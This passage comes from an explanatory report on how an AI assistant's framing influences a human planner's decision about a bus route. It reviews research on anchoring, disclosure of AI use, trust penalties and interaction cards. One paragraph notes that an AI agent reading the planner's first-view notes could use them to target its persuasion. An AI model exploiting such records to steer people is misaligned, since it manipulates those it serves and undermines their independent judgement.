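The colleague should get the county's original request and the basic figures for costs and passengers, rather than a table of costs per passenger, which would pass on the assistant's criterion along with the evidence. Some of the assistant's influence may still get through, because the planner decided what to collect. If nobody asked the bus's 60 passengers how else they could travel, the colleague won't have that information either.

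If the colleague also chooses cost per passenger and recommends vans, a trained planner can evidently reach that conclusion without the assistant, which makes it more plausible that the original planner would have too. If the colleague judges the route by how many people can travel and keeps the bus, the assistant may be the reason for the difference, or the two planners may simply disagree about public transport. Asking a second colleague would help separate these explanations but would take another day. For most decisions, the first entry is probably the only step worth doing every time.

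Writing down a first view may itself make the planner stick more closely to it. Partly for this reason, Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask about opinions before their co-writing experiment. The best evidence here comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

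The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They identified 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. Recording a diagnosis first didn't noticeably lengthen the work.

Whether this stubbornness helps depends on whether the advice is right. On the findings that experts should most easily agree on, the radiologists who committed to an answer first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. These are small differences between small groups, but they are consistent with *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses an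 earlier experiment. It concludes that deciding alone first can improve how people use AI advice without necessarily helping them recognise when the AI's judgement is better than theirs.

Because of anchoring, the protocol's entries may show less influence than the assistant would have had on a planner who wrote nothing down. The planner could try to limit the anchoring by listing two or three possible criteria in the first entry and noting what evidence would change their mind, but whether this works is an open question.

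The planner should also keep the entries where the assistant can't read them. In the stock experiment, the AI had each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, and was instructed to open with the main risk of the participant's favourite company whenever the two rankings differed. Rahman and colleagues warn that a record of someone's earlier position can become "a persuasion asset". An agent with access to the planner's project folder could learn from the first entry which view it had to argue against.

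## Telling others how AI was used

The county officials who receive the report on day 21 can't see the planner's notes, logs or dated entries unless the planner shares them. The usual way to tell others about AI use is a disclosure statement, in which the people responsible for the work tell readers, editors or employers how they used AI. Journals and conferences began asking for these statements in 2023, so most of the evidence about them comes from scientific papers rather than council reports.

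### What authors have to declare

A full disclosure statement covers which tool was used, the tasks it helped with, how much of the work it did, and who takes responsibility for the result. Few rules require all four. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. Most of these policies borrowed closely from those of professional societies, none of which specified the details a statement must include.

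The machine learning conference ICLR now gives much more detailed instructions. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with conceptual frameworks, hypotheses and experimental design, among other tasks. It only recommends disclosure for brainstorming, finding research topics and structuring a paper. In its sample statement, authors list the tasks they used AI for and the tasks that require disclosure but for which they did not use AI, describe how they checked the results, and take responsibility for the content.

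If the county used this template, the planner could honestly write that an AI assistant had helped with brainstorming and an early draft, that they had checked every figure, and that they took responsibility for the report. An official reading this would learn nothing about cost per passenger. The planner might classify that criterion as a "conceptual framework", but only if they noticed that it was one. Even then, the template has a space for the task but not for the idea that came out of it, though ICLR does invite authors to add as much detail as they like.

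Real statements can be vaguer still. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of them from papers submitted to ICLR 2027. One author had used AI to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research itself.

The 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosing AI use was more necessary for research design than for writing, and more necessary when people had been less involved. Of 21 tasks, they ranked proposing hypotheses third in need for disclosure and finding research topics or gaps sixteenth, although the choice of topic can shape everything that follows. The disclosure statements in papers mostly mention polishing text and editing code. Among 13,867 statements from two conferences, 98% at one and 77% at the other contained no declaration of responsibility.

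### How many authors disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) is the largest study of compliance with AI disclosure rules. Of the 5,114 journals they examined in January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu then searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

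To estimate how many authors had really used AI, the researchers compared the adjectives in papers' abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. Suppose an adjective appears once per 1,000 words in human text and 11 times per 1,000 words in AI text. If it appears three times per 1,000 words in a large group of abstracts, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would explain the figure. The actual method finds the mixture that best fits all the adjectives together. It gives an estimate for a group of papers but can't identify which ones used AI.

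By this estimate, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use in early 2025 for every one that disclosed it. AI text also grew about as much in journals with policies as in those without. Three other detection methods showed similar trends, but the ratio is still rough. The adjectives don't distinguish passages an AI wrote from those it only polished, and some human writing resembles AI text. The 76 disclosures were all in methods or acknowledgements sections, so the search may have missed some elsewhere. Some policies may also have been too new to affect the papers.

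Like AI detectors, this method measures only wording, so it would miss an author who took a research question from an assistant but wrote the paper alone. The gap between use and disclosure could therefore be much wider for ideas than for text, but nobody has measured it.

Asking authors directly seems to help. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found disclosures in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) over the following months. That rate is far above He and Bu's figures but far below the 50% to 76% of researchers who report using AI in surveys. Of the authors who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing. The results also list translation, data analysis and literature searches, but not developing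 ideas or research questions.

| Papers | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Varied, with a policy at about 70% of journals | 0.43% disclosed AI use |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Authors had to disclose and describe AI use | 5.7% disclosed AI use |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Authors had to disclose any use of a language model | 64% included a statement |
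| Sample of 160 ICLR 2027 submissions (Leysen and colleagues) | Every paper had to include a section on AI use | None reported using no AI |

These figures come from different years and fields, and machine learning researchers probably use AI more than medical researchers do and are more willing to admit it. Still, a mandatory section probably explains part of the difference, because authors can't forget to write one.

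### Why authors leave it out

He and Bu suggest that authors fear for their reputation and are unsure which uses they have to disclose. Alex Glynn, a research literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, calls non-disclosure "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*).

Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and owns an author services company, also puts fear first. He reports in The Scholarly Kitchen that his company gets more and more requests to remove signs of AI from texts. But he also describes researchers who don't know what the rules cover, and others who hardly notice that their email or word processor includes AI. He asks what authors should do if "the entire research question was AI's idea", and notes that most guidelines don't go into such detail.

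One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. His rule is close to asking whether the result depended on the AI, which is a sensible question in principle. But people tend to underestimate how much an AI's advice influenced them, as they did in the trolley experiments, so the planner could follow the rule in good faith and still leave the criterion out of the disclosure.

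Forgetting is another possible cause, and Glynn's word does not fit it. People who put an AI's idea into their own words often remember the idea as theirs, so some authors may sign a false statement they believe is true. None of the compliance studies can separate these cases from fear, confusion or unnoticed use, because in all four the disclosure is simply missing. Clearer rules would help authors who are confused, but those who forget need a note made when they used the AI.

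Some people sign a text alone even though they know an AI wrote it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people created postcards with a version of GPT-3 and published them on a website. Participants tended to say that the AI-written texts belonged more to the AI than to themselves. Yet only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field, depending on how they had used it.

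In a second experiment with 96 people, participants chose authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named it. When the researchers presented a text as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited someone other than themselves. People may have realised from the list that they could name an AI, but other details of the experiment had changed too. The texts were postcards rather than professional work, and the second experiment took place in December 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The results still suggest that an empty text box is a poor way to ask people who wrote a text.

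Writers and readers also disagree about when disclosure matters. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to judge invented situations as either a reader or a writer. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. Letting the AI take the lead made disclosure seem more necessary to readers but less necessary to writers. Both groups thought it more necessary when a lot of the AI's text went directly into the final version. By that standard, the planner would feel little need to disclose anything, because none of the assistant's sentences are left.

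### What disclosure does to trust

Authors have some reason to fear a penalty for disclosing AI use. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. According to the University of Arizona, trust fell by 18% among investors judging a firm and by 20% among clients judging a graphic designer. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, so the planner would also take a risk by staying silent.

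Later studies mostly found similar results. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* found the penalty in a new experiment and a replication, and links it to readers seeing the work as less typical, committed and authentic. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use lowered appreciation of creative writing, and that several attempted remedies failed to remove the effect. That project consisted of 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, according to the trade article *The authenticity penalty* (2026).

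The label itself seems to cause much of the penalty. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers did not penalize AI-altered posts overall when they saw no label. However, Leysen and colleagues report in *LLM or Human?* (2026) that machine learning experts rated research abstracts higher when they knew how AI had been involved than when they had to guess. The experts most often chose the version that a person had written and an AI had edited.

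*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment with 34 news readers in which detailed disclosures of AI use lowered trust, while a single line did not. The experiment was very small, but if the result holds, it is a problem for anyone who wants to disclose that a framing came from AI, because a single line has little room to explain this.

The newest evidence concerns AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use alongside human ones. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI models rated the versions from 0 to 10. The table compares each statement with one saying that the authors had used no AI.

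| What the statement said the AI did | Change in average rating, across models and settings |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Gave feedback on the design and helped interpret results | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 |

None of the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant. Three of the six models significantly marked down papers whose experiments an AI agent had planned and run, and all six marked down papers credited entirely to AI. Even small penalties can affect which papers are accepted. In a simulation where one AI reviewer made that decision, stating that an agent had planned and run the experiments led several of the models to reject 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers they would otherwise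 have accepted. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating.

The third row is mildly encouraging for the planner, since feedback on study design is fairly close to what the assistant gave on day 1. The last two rows give authors a reason to understate what the AI did in the cases where readers most want to know.

Disclosure can succeed even when it lowers trust. If the county learns that the assistant proposed the criterion and that nobody compared it with another, officials should be a little less sure of the recommendation, but that is no reason to distrust the passenger counts. Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the work more closely rather than simply lower its rating. If the disclosure identifies the criterion, officials at least know where to look.

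### Levels of involvement and interaction cards

Mathematicians urgently need better ways to describe AI's role, because it now ranges from checking a reference to doing everything. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released with only the company's name as author. One response is to assign each piece of work a level of AI involvement.

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, distinguish five levels of AI use in mathematics and machine learning:

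- **0, classical:** the researcher uses no AI.
- **1, consultant:** a chatbot answers specific questions.
- **2, typist:** the AI writes text or code, and the researcher reviews it.
- **3, collaborator:** an agent carries out a task and then waits for the next one.
- **4, research associate:** an agent works through a research plan for hours or days while the researcher steers and checks.

The planner's project would be at level 1, where Zimmer and colleagues expect the core intellectual work to remain with the researcher. But the assistant supplied the criterion. The scale measures how independently the AI works, and an assistant can greatly influence a conclusion by answering one question.

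Google DeepMind researchers proposed a simpler scale alongside their work on Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises mathematical proofs. Level H is for primarily human work, C for collaboration in which both contribute something essential, and A for work the AI did essentially on its own. A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates how significant the result is.

The choice between H and C depends partly on whether the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves. The planner would probably say yes and choose H, and no reader could check that answer. The researchers also discuss cases where talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI makes no real mathematical contribution. They would call this level H too, meaning primarily human, even though the research might not have happened without the AI.

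Their other proposal, the human–AI interaction card, is more useful for tracing an idea. It is a short table of who contributed what, in order, with a link to the original prompts and answers. One card describes a paper by the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, who asked Aletheia about a difficult extension of an earlier result. It returned an outline of a proof with the crucial ideas, and they then worked out the details and found simpler proofs. As in the bus-route case, an AI supplied the plan and people did the writing, but here readers can see that from the card.

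A card for the planner might look like this:

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Planner, day 1 | Asked how to approach the decision |
| Assistant, day 1 | Proposed judging the route by cost per passenger |
| Assistant, day 3 | Listed four options, including vans, and called the merger impractical |
| Planner, day 3 | Dropped the merger without working out its cost |
| Planner, day 9 | Rewrote the case in their own words |
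| Assistant, day 15 | Agreed with the planner's preference for vans |

An official could read this card in a minute and see that the agreement on day 15 came after the assistant's own suggestions. The card can record an idea because each row describes a contribution rather than a type of task. But someone has to decide which exchanges to include, and a planner who has forgotten day 1 would leave out the most important row. The school bus is missing from this card, as it is from every other record. The DeepMind researchers say their own exchanges were tidy enough for this format, but other exchanges may not be.

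They also suggest a minimum standard for levels C and A, which is to publish the prompts and answers containing the AI's essential new insights. It would not apply to the planner who had chosen level H.

### Handing over the full log

A reader who doesn't want to rely on the author's selection could ask for the full log, which would include the proposal from day 1 even if the planner had forgotten it.

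ICLR already has a rule like this for its reviewers. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a language model for any part of a review must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Their own assessment serves the same purpose as the planner's entry from before day 1. Another approach is to ask for records only when a question comes up. One journal, whose policy appears in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, reserves the right to request authors' prompts.

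People can easily stage such evidence. A reviewer could consult a model first, write the "original" assessment afterwards, and submit only a later conversation about grammar. A planner could get the criterion from one assistant and then present it to another as their own. The second log would be genuine and complete but misleading. This can also happen unintentionally, as the planner's conversation on day 15 looks exactly like a staged one. Software that records typing, such as Grammarly Authorship, makes staging slower but can't rule it out.

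Logs also contain things unrelated to the question. Three weeks of conversations about a bus route might include passengers' complaints, a colleague's health or a blunt remark about a councillor. Removing these takes time and gives the planner a chance to remove other things too. Protecting privacy can also conflict with keeping evidence. Under the *Intro LLM Policy* of ICML, another machine learning conference, reviewers who are allowed to use AI can upload papers only to tools that limit how long they keep data and don't train on it. This protects authors, but once a tool deletes the conversations, they can't be used as evidence unless the reviewer has saved a copy.

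If a bus company or a passengers' group brought a legal challenge against the county's decision, its lawyers might also ask for records of how the planner reached it. Whether they would get them depends on the country and the type of case. A half-formed thought from day 2, such as "do these passengers really matter?", could then look like a reason for the decision. Like the designers who kept damaging reasons out of their records, people who expect strangers to read their chats may start to write for those strangers, which would make the log weaker evidence of how they think.

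For most work, a card with the few relevant exchanges attached is probably a better compromise. The planner can keep the rest for a fixed period in case someone has a good reason to ask for it.

### Asking authors to explain the work

Another option is to test whether the author understands the work, regardless of how it was produced. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will try this in 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work. The rules are experimental, and there are no results yet.

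A test like this serves one purpose of disclosure very well: making sure that somebody can answer for the work. An author who takes responsibility in a written statement may not be able to defend a single step, and a video makes that harder to hide. The test also doesn't require anyone to remember where an idea came from, or penalise those who admit it. An author can still rehearse a script that an AI wrote, so live questions would be a stricter test.

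The planner would do well on video, since they rewrote the whole case on day 9 and could explain every figure. But a prepared explanation might never mention the choice of criterion, because the planner has stopped seeing it as a choice. An official could raise it by asking why the planner used cost per passenger when the bus carries 20 more people for 360 euros a day. The planner would then have to defend the criterion on its merits, and the county could judge the answer without knowing who had proposed the criterion.

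Understanding a conclusion doesn't show who deserves credit for it or whether two people reached it independently. Suppose a neighbouring county has also just chosen vans for a similar route, and officials take this as confirmation. Both planners might explain their reasoning perfectly. But if both had asked the same assistant how to approach the decision, their criterion would have come from a single source, and the officials could find that out only if the planners told them.
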